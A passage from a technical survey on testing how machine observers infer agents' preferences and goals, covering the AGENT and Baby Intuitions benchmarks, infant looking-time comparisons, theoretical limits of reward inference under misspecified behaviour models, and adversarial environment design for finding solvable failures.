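*Modeling Surprise in a Physically Grounded Joint Inference of Preference, Knowledge, and Perceptual Access* (Chen, Chung and colleagues, 2024) extends AGENT to agents that can't see everything. In one of its three new trial types, the agent sees only one of the two objects during familiarisation and goes to it. This is weak evidence of its preference, because it may not have known about the other object. When the agent later sees both and chooses the other one, people are only mildly surprised. The same switch surprises them more if the agent knew about both objects from the start.

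ToMnet-G trained on 360 of the new trials but still put 10 of the 24 test pairs (41.7%) in the wrong order. Its surprise margins, the differences between its ratings for the two videos in a pair, correlated with people's at only 0.38, compared with 0.85 for a new inverse planner that also infers what the agent has seen and knows. Because ToMnet-G had trained on this scenario, it failed to learn the scenario rather than to transfer to it, and 360 trials may have been too few.

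The planner's correlation of 0.85 also needs some care, because Chen and colleagues standardised its ratings within each pair, which gave it a nearly constant margin of about 2.0 in two of the three trial types. The correlation must therefore come mostly from the planner's lower surprise in the third type, where the agent saw one object. The experiment was designed to test that distinction, but capturing it is a much coarser result than matching people's surprise from trial to trial.

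Nobody appears to have published scores for 2025 or 2026 models on AGENT's own leave-out splits. The nearest results are for vision-language models, which take both images and text. *Vision Language Models See What You Want but not What You See* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2024) tested 37 of them on 100 questions about intentions, some using cartoon scenes like AGENT's. All the models beat chance, and the best came close to human accuracy. However, each question used a single image, which leaves little room to show how a particular agent behaved before. Gao and colleagues suggest that models may answer such questions from associations between actions and their surroundings.

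In *Cross-Task Dissociation in Frontier Vision-Language Model Theory of Mind*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested nine leading models on animated triangles that psychologists use to study how people attribute intentions. The models responded much like typical adults to triangles that moved at random or pursued simple goals, but attributed too little intention when one triangle tried to influence what the other thought. AGENT's scenarios are closer to the simple-goal animations, so current models might do well on them. However, a good score on one test may not carry over to another. In the same study, no model was closest to typical adults on both the triangles and a task that required taking someone else's visual perspective.

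Even a high AGENT score from these models would be hard to interpret, because a model trained on much of the internet may have seen the benchmark, the infant experiments behind it and many videos of walls stopping objects.

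## The Baby Intuitions Benchmark: training on parts and testing on their combination

AGENT holds out one kind of situation at a time, whereas the Baby Intuitions Benchmark (BIB) has a single fixed split, in which training covers several abilities separately and the test requires them together. This split is compositional, meaning that it holds out combinations of familiar parts. The networks that Gandhi and colleagues trained predicted the parts accurately but failed on several of the combinations. Other researchers' hand-built observer got nearly everything right, but they had seen the tests before building it.

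### What training covers and what it leaves out

BIB's animations show simple shapes moving around a 10 by 10 grid, seen from above. Each episode has eight familiarisation trials, in which an agent behaves consistently, and then a test trial. The background training consists of 28,000 episodes in four tasks:

- Single object (10,000 episodes): an agent finds its way to an object, which appears in varying places.
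- Preference without navigation (10,000): two objects lie very close to the agent's starting point, and it always takes the same one.
- Multiple agents (4,000): one object lies close to the starting point, and at some point a new agent replaces the original one.
- Instrumental action (4,000): a green barrier confines the agent. The agent picks up a key and puts it in a lock, the barrier disappears, and the agent goes to the object.

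The evaluation has five tasks with 1,000 episodes each. In the preference test, the two objects are further away, so the observer has to combine what it learned about preferences and about navigation. The multi-agent test gives an agent a preference and then sometimes replaces the agent. In the inaccessible-goal test, walls may enclose the preferred object. The efficiency test changes the obstacles after familiarisation, and the instrumental test puts the green barrier around the object instead of around the agent.

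One part of the efficiency test goes beyond recombination because it includes agents that make pointless detours. All the agents in background training move efficiently, as Hein and Diepold (2023) note in *Comparing Intuitions about Agents’ Goals, Preferences and Actions in Human Infants*. This part therefore holds out a kind of agent, while the rest of BIB mostly holds out situations. Gandhi and colleagues don't expect the background training to cover everything, and they allow observers to have other training or built-in knowledge.

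### Pairs that make a shortcut fail

As in AGENT, the score is the share of pairs that the observer puts in the right order. It is given here as a percentage, so guessing scores 50. Gandhi and colleagues usually made the unexpected video look more like the familiarisation trials, so that an observer relying on appearance would choose wrongly.

The preference test follows a 1998 experiment by Amanda Woodward, in which infants watched a hand reach repeatedly for one of two toys. After the toys swapped places, the infants looked longer when the hand reached to the old place for the other toy. In BIB, an agent goes to the same object in roughly the same place eight times, and then the two objects swap places. The agent goes to its usual object in the expected video and to its usual place in the unexpected one. An observer that has learned that agents return to the same place gets every pair of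 videos wrong.

| Test | Simple rule | Score of the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Preference | The agent returns to the same place | 0 |
| Preference | The agent goes to the nearer object | About 50 |
| Efficiency, old path against efficient path | The agent repeats its old path | 0 |
| Efficiency, paths of equal duration | Longer trips are more surprising | About 50 |
| Efficiency, rational against irrational agent | Every agent takes the shortest path | About 50 |
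| Instrumental, barrier blocks the object in one video | The agent goes straight to the object | About 50 |

As in AGENT, a score far below chance suggests that the model is following a rule that gives the wrong answer on the test pairs. If the pairs are instead balanced so that the rule is right about half the time, as they are for distance, a model that follows the rule scores the same as one that guesses. Researchers then have to examine the individual predictions to distinguish the two.

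An observer can get the inaccessible-goal pairs right without knowing anything about preferences. The agent goes to its less preferred object in both videos, but walls enclose the preferred object in only one of them. In that video, the observer will confidently expect the agent to go to the only object it can reach. In the other, both objects are within reach, so the observer will give each a probability of about one half. It will therefore find the agent's choice more surprising there, which is the correct response. Stojnić, Gandhi and colleagues (2023), in *Commonsense psychology in human infants and machines*, offer this as a possible explanation for one network's success.

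### How the first networks did

Gandhi and colleagues trained three networks that, like ToMnet, summarise an agent from its past behaviour. Two use behaviour cloning (BC), learning to predict the agent's next move. BC-MLP encodes sampled moves separately and averages them, while BC-RNN processes them in order with a recurrent network. Video-RNN also processes the trials in order, but predicts the next frame of the video. For all three, surprise is the largest prediction error in the test trial.

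| Test | BC-MLP | BC-RNN | Video-RNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preference | 26.3 | 48.3 | 47.6 |
| Multi-agent | 48.7 | 48.2 | 50.3 |
| Inaccessible goal | 76.9 | 81.6 | 74.0 |
| Efficiency: old path | 94.0 | 92.8 | 99.2 |
| Efficiency: equal duration | 99.1 | 99.1 | 99.9 |
| Efficiency: irrational agent | 73.8 | 56.5 | 50.1 |
| Instrumental: no barrier | 98.8 | 98.8 | 99.7 |
| Instrumental: barrier out of the way | 55.2 | 78.2 | 77.0 |
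| Instrumental: blocking barrier | 47.1 | 56.8 | 62.9 |

BC-MLP's score of 26.3 on preferences shows that it had learned the goal's location instead of its identity. If it followed the same-place rule in some pairs and guessed in the rest, it must have followed the rule in about 47% of all pairs. The recurrent networks scored close to chance, but they had a bias towards the nearer object, predicting that the agent would go to it in about 70% of trials, whatever the agent had chosen before.

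All three networks predicted efficient paths very well, but the recurrent ones barely distinguished an agent that had always moved efficiently from one that had made pointless detours in all eight familiarisation trials. The instrumental scores fell sharply when the barrier blocked the way to the object, which fits a rule of predicting that the agent goes straight to the object.

Gandhi and colleagues tried a fourth network, based on offline reinforcement learning. It received a reward for each familiarisation move, calculated from the agent's distance to its goal, and still scored only 45.7 on preferences.

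Unfamiliar shapes were a smaller problem. When Gandhi and colleagues replaced the agents and objects with new ones, Video-RNN's preference score barely changed (47.4) and its old-path score stayed at 98.5. However, its inaccessible-goal score fell to 61.7.

### Why success on the training tasks was misleading

Gandhi and colleagues held out 20% of the background episodes for validation, and the networks predicted these well. On the preference task, the two BC networks had a mean squared error of 0.02, equivalent to missing the agent's next position by about three pixels in a frame 200 pixels wide.

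But these validation episodes have the same structure as the training episodes. In 18,000 of the 28,000 background episodes, the agent has only one object to end up at, so an observer can predict what it will do without using the familiarisation trials. Only the preference task requires them. A network could learn to use an agent's preference when both objects are very close and otherwise expect the agent to go to the nearest object. That rule would fit every background episode, but its preference score at test would be about 50.

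The networks may have learned something like this, but nobody has shown that they did. Another explanation, which Gandhi and colleagues suggest, is that the recurrent networks may not have coped with the longer trials in the test, because the objects are close together in preference training and the familiarisation trials are therefore short. Gradually moving the objects further away in training could test both explanations.

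Part of the failure may also have come before transfer, if a network hadn't learned the individual training tasks well enough to combine them. When Stojnić and colleagues retrained the networks, BC-RNN's error on the preference training task was about ten times BC-MLP's.

BIB provides no training episodes from the evaluation families, so the published scores don't give a transfer gap. Training an observer on distant pairs of objects would show how much of the preference failure comes from the combination's absence from training and how much from the networks themselves.

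### Later networks

Hein and Diepold used a video transformer, which compares small patches of different frames. It scored 80.8 on preferences, so an observer can score well above chance on this test by learning from the background episodes. It did almost as well with one familiarisation trial as with eight.

The transformer's errors were still traceable to the training data. In training, the key is always next to the agent. In 47% of instrumental tests, the transformer at least partly predicted the key's position as the agent's first step, although the key was usually far away. It also often predicted that the green barrier would vanish towards the end of an episode, even when the agent hadn't used the key. It nevertheless ordered 84.7% of the instrumental pairs correctly, so the order of two errors can reveal little about the mechanism behind them.

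*Neural Reasoning about Agents' Goals, Preferences, and Actions* (Bortoletto, Shi and Bulling, 2024) presents the next network, IRENE, which is designed to encode spatial relations, such as which objects are next to each other. Its input is data files that list the position, shape and colour of everything in the scene. IRENE scored 85.7 on irrational agents and 83.5 on blocking barriers, both well above earlier networks, but only 48.5 on preferences.

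Bortoletto and colleagues also trained IRENE on every combination of the four background tasks, which tests the idea behind BIB directly. Trained on all four, it scored 74.9 on the multi-agent test. Every version that lacked either the preference task or the multiple-agents task scored between 48 and 56, so the network needed both. Having both wasn't always enough, because the version trained on everything except the single-object task scored about 51. On the preference test, no combination changed the score by more than two points.

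Removing the instrumental task from training raised IRENE's instrumental score from 71.5 to 80.4. The score is an average over three parts of the test, and ignoring the green barrier is correct in two of them. A network that has never seen the barrier tends to ignore it, so it scored higher on average than the version trained on the task.

The multi-agent result is harder to interpret. Bortoletto and colleagues conclude that IRENE binds preferences to particular agents, but it couldn't predict preferences when there was only one agent. A variant that encoded only relations between neighbouring things scored 98.2 on the multi-agent test, 49.8 on preferences and 31.7 on the old-path test.

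One possible reason is that the objects move around during familiarisation in the multi-agent test, so an observer can't mistake location for preference. Another is that in some pairs, a familiar agent and a new one both go to the object the familiar agent used to avoid. An observer that found new agents easier to predict for any reason would get those pairs right. Gandhi and colleagues also describe the opposite comparison, in which both agents go to the preferred object and the familiar agent should be less surprising. Separate scores for the two comparisons would help settle the question.

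No BIB scores appear to have been published for the leading models of 2025 or 2026, and the results from these small networks are weak evidence of how those models would perform. A successor, *An Infant-Cognition Inspired Machine Benchmark for Identifying Agency, Affiliation, Belief, and Intention*, extends the approach to social scenes.

### A Bayesian observer built by hand

In *Solving the Baby Intuitions Benchmark with a Hierarchically Bayesian Theory of Mind*, Zhi-Xuan, Gothoskar and colleagues (2022) took the opposite approach. They wrote a model of how agents behave and used Bayes' rule to infer the unknowns. In the model, each agent has its own probabilities of choosing each object and its own efficiency, β. It picks a goal using those probabilities, leaving out any object it can't reach, and then moves as a Boltzmann-rational planner.

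The observer assigns probabilities to five values of β, from 0.2 to 0.8. Each straight step reduces the total reward by one unit, so in open space a step towards the goal is worth two units more than a step directly away from it. The step towards the goal is therefore about five times as likely as the step away when β is 0.8, but only 1.5 times as likely when β is 0.2. After eight trials of detours, the observer assigns more probability to low values of β, so it no longer treats further detours as unlikely.

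The observer learns preferences by the same counting rule as in the random-agent study, with α = 1. After eight choices of the same object out of two, the probability that the agent will choose it again is (8 + 1)/(8 + 2), or 0.9. The observer then measures how far its beliefs about the goal shift during the test trial, and converts the shift into a plausibility between 0 and 1. The published weights, in the usual logistic formula, give the following values when the agent's goal becomes certain:

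| Test trial | Probability given to that goal beforehand | Shift in belief | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar agent takes its usual object | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.99 |
| Familiar agent takes the other object | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.01 |
| New agent takes the other object | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.51 |
| Familiar agent takes the other object because its usual one is out of reach | 1.0 | 0 | 1.00 |

This one calculation gives the right order in the preference, multi-agent and inaccessible-goal tests. To get the final rating, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues multiply this plausibility by two others, one for changes in the estimate of β and one for moves that the model can't explain.

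| Test | Video transformer | IRENE | Bayesian observer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preference | 80.8 | 48.5 | 99.7 |
| Multi-agent | 49.2 | 74.9 | 99.2 |
| Inaccessible goal | 85.5 | 85.8 | 99.7 |
| Efficiency: old path | 97.5 | 98.1 | 94.9 |
| Efficiency: equal duration | 99.7 | 100.0 | 97.2 |
| Efficiency: irrational agent | 34.1 | 85.7 | 96.6 |
| Instrumental: no barrier | 97.9 | 78.4 | 98.8 |
| Instrumental: barrier out of the way | 91.9 | 52.4 | 97.0 |
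| Instrumental: blocking barrier | 64.2 | 83.5 | 99.7 |

### Solvable, but not held out

The Bayesian observer's scores show that the episodes contain enough information to solve the tests, provided the observer starts with suitable assumptions. When no network has trained on the evaluation families, this is useful because it rules out missing evidence as the reason the networks score at chance. The observer's scores don't show that those assumptions could be learned from the background episodes, which Zhi-Xuan and colleagues didn't use.

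The scores are weak evidence of transfer because Zhi-Xuan and colleagues knew the evaluation families when they built the observer. Separate preferences for each agent solve the multi-agent test, the rule about unreachable objects solves the inaccessible-goal test, and an adjustable β solves the test with irrational agents. They wrote the rules for keys and locks by hand. To set the weights in the plausibility formulas, they generated 220 episodes similar to the evaluation episodes, including implausible ones, and they tuned the remaining coefficients manually. The evaluation families therefore weren't held out by the definition used here. Bortoletto and colleagues declined to compare IRENE with this observer, citing its strong assumptions and tailored measure of surprise.

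Still, the tuning involved only six numbers, far too few to store the answers to nine kinds of test. The result comes mostly from the assumptions that agents have stable preferences and plan their routes, and BIPaCK's success on AGENT rested on much the same assumptions. IRENE reads the same data files and was at chance on preferences, so exact knowledge of the scene does not explain the result by itself.

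A better test would freeze the Bayesian observer and give it a family that someone else designed afterwards. An agent might, for example, alternate between two objects. After four visits to each, the observer would assign both a probability of 0.5, so a break in the pattern would be no more surprising than a continuation. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues say that structured models generalise well in the environment they are designed for, but take more work to build as environments and goals become more complex.

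Designers can also supply a single concept and let the network learn the rest. In *Concepts Learned Visually by Infants Can Contribute to Visual Learning and Understanding*, Treger and Ullman (2025) trained networks on sequences of pictures in which people, animals and hands return to the same object, while things such as books return to the same place. On new actors, a network given the label "animate" or "inanimate" reached 100% accuracy, compared with 65% for one without it. The network was not told what the label meant, but the label marks exactly the distinction that determines the answer. The result is therefore better evidence that having the right concept helps than that a network can discover it.

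### Infants on the same videos

BIB's correct answers come from earlier experiments with infants, most of which used richer scenes, such as a real hand reaching for a toy. Stojnić and colleagues showed BIB's own videos to 11-month-olds over Zoom and measured how long they looked. The main experiment included 58 infants, with 47 to 49 in each of six tasks.

The infants looked longer at the unexpected video in two of the six tasks, when an agent went to its usual place instead of its usual object (p = 0.049) and when an efficient agent took an inefficient path (p = 0.008). Both results also appeared in a smaller first experiment. In the other four tasks, Stojnić and colleagues found no reliable difference, though in the multi-agent task the infants tended to look longer at the supposedly expected video.

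These null results don't show that infants lack the abilities. The new agent appeared only in the expected multi-agent video, so its novelty may have attracted attention. Changes to the walls may have made the test scene look like a different place, and the infants had no experience with the key and lock. But the null results do mean that a score near 100 on BIB shows agreement with its designers' answers and isn't evidence that a model matches infants on these videos.

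Stojnić and colleagues also compared the average surprise of infants and networks across the six tasks. All three original networks differed from the infants by more (0.297 to 0.492) than a hypothetical observer that is never surprised (0.143). But the infants' average differences were small, so an observer that always answers zero was bound to come fairly close. The networks' failure on preferences is better evidence that they differ from infants, because the infants expected agents to pursue objects and none of the three networks did.

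In the test with irrational agents, BIB counts it as correct to be less surprised when a previously inefficient agent makes another detour. Stojnić and colleagues interpret the infants' behaviour as showing that they expect all agents, by default, to be efficient in a new environment. If this interpretation is right, the video transformer's score of 34.1 is closer to infant intuition than the Bayesian observer's 96.6. But the evidence for it is thin, because neither the infants' surprise at the inefficient agent (p = 0.119) nor the difference from their surprise at the efficient one was statistically significant.

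## Demonstrators constructed to defeat reward inference

BIB, AGENT and the biased gridworlds use test cases that were chosen in advance. Another way to test an observer is to search for a demonstrator that it will misinterpret. Such demonstrators are easy to construct, but some would defeat any observer, so failing on those is not evidence of poor inference.

### One policy, three explanations

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, consider an observer that already knows which action a demonstrator takes in every state. The observer has to split this policy, π, into a reward function and a planner that turns the reward into π. Any reward function will do, because some planner always connects it to π. Armstrong and Mindermann construct three explanations that fit every policy:

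- An indifferent planner produces π whatever the reward is, so the reward could be zero everywhere.
- A greedy planner takes the action with the highest immediate reward. The reward is 1 for the action that π takes in each state and 0 for all others.
- An anti-greedy planner takes the action with the lowest immediate reward. The reward is the negative of the one above.

Suppose a demonstrator always walks towards a coin. It may do so regardless of what it wants, it may like every step towards the coin, or it may hate every such step and always do what it hates most. Moving the coin doesn't tell these explanations apart, because all three predict that the demonstrator will follow it.

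Preferring simple explanations doesn't help either. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces its planner and reward. Any program that describes a person's real planner and reward can also compute the person's policy, and a few extra lines turn that policy into any of the three explanations above. All three are therefore almost as short as the shortest possible explanation. Reversing both the real planner and reward also takes only a few extra lines, so we can't use simplicity to tell what a person wants from its exact opposite.

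The argument assumes a reasonable programming language, since someone could design a language in which the right answer is a single symbol. Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, less formally, that the right answer is probably much longer than the three degenerate ones, because it would have to specify every human bias in detail, including why irrelevant numbers affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine.

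They conclude that an observer needs "normative assumptions" about planners or rewards that it can't get from behaviour. A learned observer gets these assumptions from its generator, which supplies the correct reward for each training demonstrator. Learned reward inference is therefore still possible under the theorem, but its success depends on assumptions that the observer's designers put into the training data.

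### When failure reveals only the prior

Suppose there are two objects, and one generator produces demonstrators that walk to the object they like, while another produces demonstrators that walk to the object they dislike. An observer sees a demonstrator walk to the left object. If the observer answers "likes the left object" with probability q, it is right with probability q on the first generator and 1 − q on the second, so the two scores add up to 100% for every observer. Testing on the second generator therefore measures only how likely the observer considered such demonstrators beforehand.

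The transfer gap doesn't correct for this. An observer trained on the second generator would score 100% on it, and one trained on the first would score zero. The gap would be 100 points, although both observers extract the same information from the walk. A better baseline is an observer trained on both generators in equal numbers. It would average 50%, which shows that the demonstrations don't contain the answer.

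A test case should therefore be solvable by an observer that doesn't know in advance which generator produced the demonstrator. Test builders can sometimes make a case solvable by adding evidence, such as showing the same demonstrator in another room and revealing which object it likes there. If it walks away from that object, the observer can infer that the demonstrator does the opposite of what it wants.

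### A tiny bias and a large error

Demonstrators that behave almost exactly as an observer expects can also mislead it. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) studies observers that assume a fixed behaviour model and infer the reward parameters θ by choosing the values that make the observed actions most likely. Hong and colleagues measure error in the behaviour model by the KL divergence between the real and assumed action probabilities, and error in the reward by the squared distance between the true and inferred θ.

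When actions are continuous, an arbitrarily small divergence can provably cause a reward error of more than half the maximum. This holds for any set of observed actions, even if each is the demonstrator's most likely action.

In an example adapted from theirs, a demonstrator picks a number a between 0 and 1 and receives a reward of a^θ(1 − a)^(1−θ). It prefers low numbers when θ is close to 0 and high numbers when θ is close to 1. The observer assumes that the demonstrator is Boltzmann-rational, sees it pick 0.99, and infers that θ is close to 1. In fact θ is close to 0, but the demonstrator has a bias that makes numbers in a tiny interval around 0.99 a billion times as likely as they would otherwise be. If the interval is 10⁻¹² wide, the demonstrator picks a number inside it only about once in 1,700 choices, and the divergence is just 0.012 nats.

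An observer that saw thousands of this demonstrator's choices would still infer a θ close to 0. The large error requires both the bias and a very unrepresentative sample. Hong and colleagues similarly note that their construction places the bias at exactly the observed actions. A fair adversarial test should fix the demonstrator first and then draw its demonstrations at random.

### When the error stays small

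Hong and colleagues also prove a more optimistic result. Averaged over random sets of demonstrations,

E‖θ̃ − θ*‖² ≤ (2/c) × KL

where θ* is the true parameter, θ̃ is the inferred one, and KL is the average divergence over the states that the demonstrator visits. The reward error is therefore at most proportional to the error in the behaviour model. The proof assumes that there is a single best-fitting θ* and that both the real and the assumed behaviour are strongly log-concave. This means that a graph of an action's log-probability against θ always curves downwards, by at least c. As θ increases, an action can become more likely and then less likely, but it can't become less likely and then more likely again.

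With unlimited data, the bound can be proved as follows. Let L(θ) be the observer's average loss on the demonstrator's actions. The inferred θ̃ minimises L, and L curves upwards by at least c, so L(θ*) − L(θ̃) is at least (c/2)‖θ̃ − θ*‖². L(θ) is also a constant plus the divergence at θ, which is never negative, so L(θ*) − L(θ̃) is at most the divergence at θ*. Combining the two inequalities gives the bound. In this version, only the assumed model has to be log-concave, and a tester can check that.

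The bound is weak when c is small. For a Boltzmann-rational choice between two options whose rewards differ by θ, the curvature is p(1 − p), where p is the probability of choosing the better option. The curvature falls from 0.25 at θ = 0 to 0.018 at θ = 4. If θ can be as large as 4, a divergence of 0.01 nats guarantees only that the average squared error is below about 1.1. The guarantee is weakest for very consistent demonstrators, whose choices reveal little about how strong their preferences are.

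Log-concavity can also fail in ordinary situations. Hong and colleagues describe a 3 by 3 grid in which going up is best if θ is between 0 and 4 or between 6 and 10, but not if it is between 4 and 6.

For some biases, they bound the divergence itself. If the demonstrator's discount factor is γ* and the observer assumes γ̃, the divergence is at most 2|A|R|γ̃ − γ*| / ((1 − γ̃)(1 − γ*)), where |A| is the number of actions and R is the largest reward. With five actions, a largest reward of 3, and discount factors of 0.98 and 0.9, the bound is 1,200 nats. A bound that large is useless in practice, so experiments are needed to check whether the errors stay small.

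### Simulated biases and ten people

In the first experiments, demonstrators moved through 8-by-4 grids with lava, a goal worth 3 and a nearer stopping place worth 1. The observer knew everything except the value of the goal. Some demonstrators were overconfident about their moves, and others were myopic. Small divergences led to small reward errors in all three grids.

Hong and colleagues found the same pattern in Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The observer had to infer the pad's horizontal position by watching demonstrators that misjudged their engines' power or hadn't finished learning the game.

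Hong and colleagues then recorded ten people playing a simplified version. The players tended to underestimate gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. The researchers trained a network to imitate these players and used it as the demonstrator. The reward error fell as they changed the observer's behaviour model step by step from near-optimal play to this imitation.

This is encouraging, but the last step makes the model identical to the demonstrator, so the error had to become small eventually. A researcher improving a model of human behaviour has no such endpoint, and may correct one bias while introducing another. The observer also had only one number to infer in each experiment. None of the experiments searched for a harmful bias, so they don't show how bad the worst plausible one would be.

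### Which wrong assumptions are harmless

Observers that infer a whole reward function can tolerate some large errors in their model of the demonstrator's behaviour. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* proves this for observers that assume Boltzmann rationality and have unlimited data. They still infer a reward with the right optimal policies if the demonstrator takes every action at least occasionally and takes the best actions most often. For example, the demonstrator can choose the best of five actions only 40% of the time, provided it chooses each of the others less often.

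A bias that makes the wrong action the most common one can harm reward inference, as Chan and colleagues illustrate with a myopic demonstrator that settles for a nearby reward.

Some very small errors in the observer's assumptions can also be harmful. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) measures the distance between two rewards on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means that they rank all policies in the same order. If the observer is wrong about the discount factor or about what the demonstrator's actions lead to, it can't guarantee a distance below 0.5 between the inferred reward and the true one, however small the mistake.

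The reason is that different rewards can produce the same behaviour. We can assign every square s a number Φ(s) and add 0.95Φ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′. With a discount factor of 0.95, the added terms cancel along any path, apart from a constant set by the starting square, so the demonstrator's behaviour doesn't change. An observer that assumes 0.95 could include these terms in its inferred reward without affecting the fit. But if someone then uses that reward with a discount factor of 0.94, the terms no longer cancel. If Φ is 1,000 on one square and zero elsewhere, they amount to a bonus of 10 for every step onto that square.

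Skalse and Abate also prove that no continuous behaviour model, including the Boltzmann-rational one, can guarantee a small reward error when the observed policy is slightly wrong. For example, a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator with β = 1 that prefers option A by 0.01 units chooses it 50.25% of the time, while one that prefers option B by the same amount chooses A 49.75% of the time. The two demonstrators behave almost identically despite having opposite preferences. Skalse and Abate criticise Hong and colleagues for using squared distance, which would treat these two rewards as nearly the same.

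Both results can be right, because they concern different sets of rewards. Skalse and Abate mostly allow every possible reward function, including ones with strange extra terms. An observer that infers only the value of a goal can't add such terms. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that restricting the possible rewards might avoid some of their negative results, but the true reward must then be among those allowed. A learned observer's goal generator restricts the rewards in a similar way, which protects the observer only if the test goals resemble the training goals.

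### Paying an adversary to find solvable failures

Researchers built all these demonstrators by hand, but a program could search for them. Reinforcement learning already has similar methods, called unsupervised environment design, in which one program chooses the environments that an agent trains in. The simplest kind is the minimax adversary, which *COvolve* (2026) defines as one that picks the environment where the agent scores lowest. In a maze, the adversary can do this by walling off the goal.

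*Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (Dennis, Jaques and colleagues, 2020) avoids this problem with a method called PAIRED. It trains a second agent, the antagonist, in the same mazes as the main agent, the protagonist. The adversary earns the antagonist's score minus the protagonist's. If the goal is out of reach, both agents fail and the adversary earns nothing. It earns the most from mazes that the antagonist solves and the protagonist doesn't.

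The difference between the two scores estimates regret, which is how far an agent falls short of the best possible score. Dennis and colleagues prove that if the adversary and the antagonist jointly play a best response to the protagonist, and the protagonist plays a best response to them, the protagonist's worst-case regret is as low as possible. In a labyrinth not seen in training, agents trained with PAIRED succeeded in 40% of trials, compared with 10% for those trained against a minimax adversary and none for those trained on random mazes.

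Later methods often have no antagonist and estimate regret in other ways. *TRACED* (2025) describes two common estimates, one based on how far the agent's results exceed its own predictions and the other on the best score the agent has achieved in that environment. *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (2026) still uses regret, while *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) uses learnability, p(1 − p), where p is the agent's success rate. Learnability is zero for environments that the agent always or never solves. *DiscoGen* (2026) lists learnability alongside regret as an objective for adversaries.

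Learnability would be a poor objective for an adversary that generates tests of reward inference. When two rewards produce identical behaviour, an observer can only guess between them and will be right half the time, which gives the maximum learnability of 0.25. The adversary would therefore select cases that no observer can solve.

In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) show that regret can expose shortcuts. They trained agents to find cheese that was nearly always in the corner of a maze, like the coin at the end of the platform game. When the training mazes were random, the agents learned to go to the corner instead of to the cheese unless the cheese was elsewhere in about 10% of the mazes. When adversaries searched for mazes with high regret, 1% was enough to prevent this.

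The adversaries did worse when they estimated regret badly. In a harder game with keys and chests, one did worse than random selection because it had to estimate the best possible score from the agent's own attempts. An adversary also can't find cases outside its search space. If every training maze had the cheese in the corner, an adversary that edits mazes could find exceptions only if its edits could move the cheese out of the corner.

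### Choosing environments for reward inference

These agents pursued goals rather than inferring them. *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Kleine Buening, Villin and Dimitrakakis, 2022) applies a similar idea to reward inference. Its observer keeps a set of plausible rewards, looks for the environment where even the best compromise between them would fall furthest short of what is achievable (the highest regret), and asks for a demonstration there. Environments where nothing can be achieved have almost no regret, so the observer tends to avoid them.

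In one experiment, a maze had three goals and several patches of lava. The demonstrator always went to the nearest goal, so repeated demonstrations in one maze could not reveal the other two. By moving the obstacles, the observer located all three goals after three rounds of two demonstrations each. Demonstrations in three random mazes didn't reveal all three.

The advantage was less consistent in simulated movement tasks. On a scale where 100 is expert performance, policies trained on the inferred rewards scored 71 in new continuous mazes when the observer chose the environments and 53 when it received random ones. The corresponding scores were 69 and 53 for a swimming robot, 52 and 56 for a hopping one, and 35 and 40 for a running one.

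Kleine Buening and colleagues searched only for informative environments, and their observer assumed that the demonstrator was nearly optimal. Nobody in the work described here has searched automatically for demonstrator biases that defeat reward inference:

| Work | What changes | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Armstrong and Mindermann | Planner and reward | Proof only |
| Hong and colleagues, adversarial bias | Demonstrator's bias | Proof and a small worked example |
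| Hong and colleagues, natural biases | Demonstrator's bias | Reward inference experiments, without a search |
| Dennis and colleagues; Abdel Sadek and colleagues | Environment | Automatic search, but for training agents |
| Kleine Buening and colleagues | Environment | Automatic search for reward inference |
| Adversary that searches over biases | Demonstrator's bias | Construction only, described below |

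### A detour with two explanations

Suppose a demonstrator can reach its goal in four steps by crossing a red square, or in six steps by crossing a blue one. Each step costs one unit. The demonstrator takes the longer route, either because crossing the red square has a reward of −5 or because crossing the blue one has a one-time reward of +5. The table below omits the goal reward, which is the same for both routes, and assumes a Boltzmann-rational choice between the routes with β = 1.

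| Grid | Fears red: short route, detour | Chance of detour | Likes blue: short route, detour | Chance of detour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both coloured squares | −9, −6 | 95% | −4, −1 | 95% |
| No red square | −4, −6 | 12% | −4, −1 | 95% |
| No blue square | −9, −6 | 95% | −4, −6 | 12% |

In the first grid, the two explanations predict the same behaviour, so a thousand demonstrations wouldn't distinguish them. One demonstration in a grid without the red square usually would. If the two explanations start out equally likely, a detour there raises the probability that the demonstrator likes blue to 89%, while the short route raises the probability that it fears red to 95%. If the demonstrator might both fear red and like blue, the observer also needs to see the third grid, because only a demonstrator with both motives would usually take the detour in all three.

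Suppose an adversary earns a reference observer's score minus the tested observer's score, averaged equally over the two rewards. If the adversary shows only the first grid, both observers score 50% and it earns nothing. If it adds a demonstration without the red square, a good reference observer scores 92%. A tested observer that interprets every detour as fear still scores 50%, so the adversary earns 42 points for finding a real weakness.

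### Searching over biases

The adversary could also change how the demonstrator plans. For example, a demonstrator that fears the red square might not notice that the square is gone. It would then take the detour in the second grid and appear to like blue. The third grid would still distinguish it from a demonstrator that likes blue and notices when the blue square is missing.

A search over such biases would need at least three restrictions. First, the adversary must not choose the reward, or it could always pick the one the tested observer gets wrong. Second, it must choose the bias before the program draws the demonstrations, so it cannot fit the bias to the data as in Hong and colleagues' proof. Third, the reference observer must not know which bias the adversary chose. Otherwise the adversary could always choose demonstrators that do the opposite of what they want, and a reference observer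 trained on them would learn to reverse every answer. The adversary would then earn up to 100 points without finding a weakness in the tested observer's inference.

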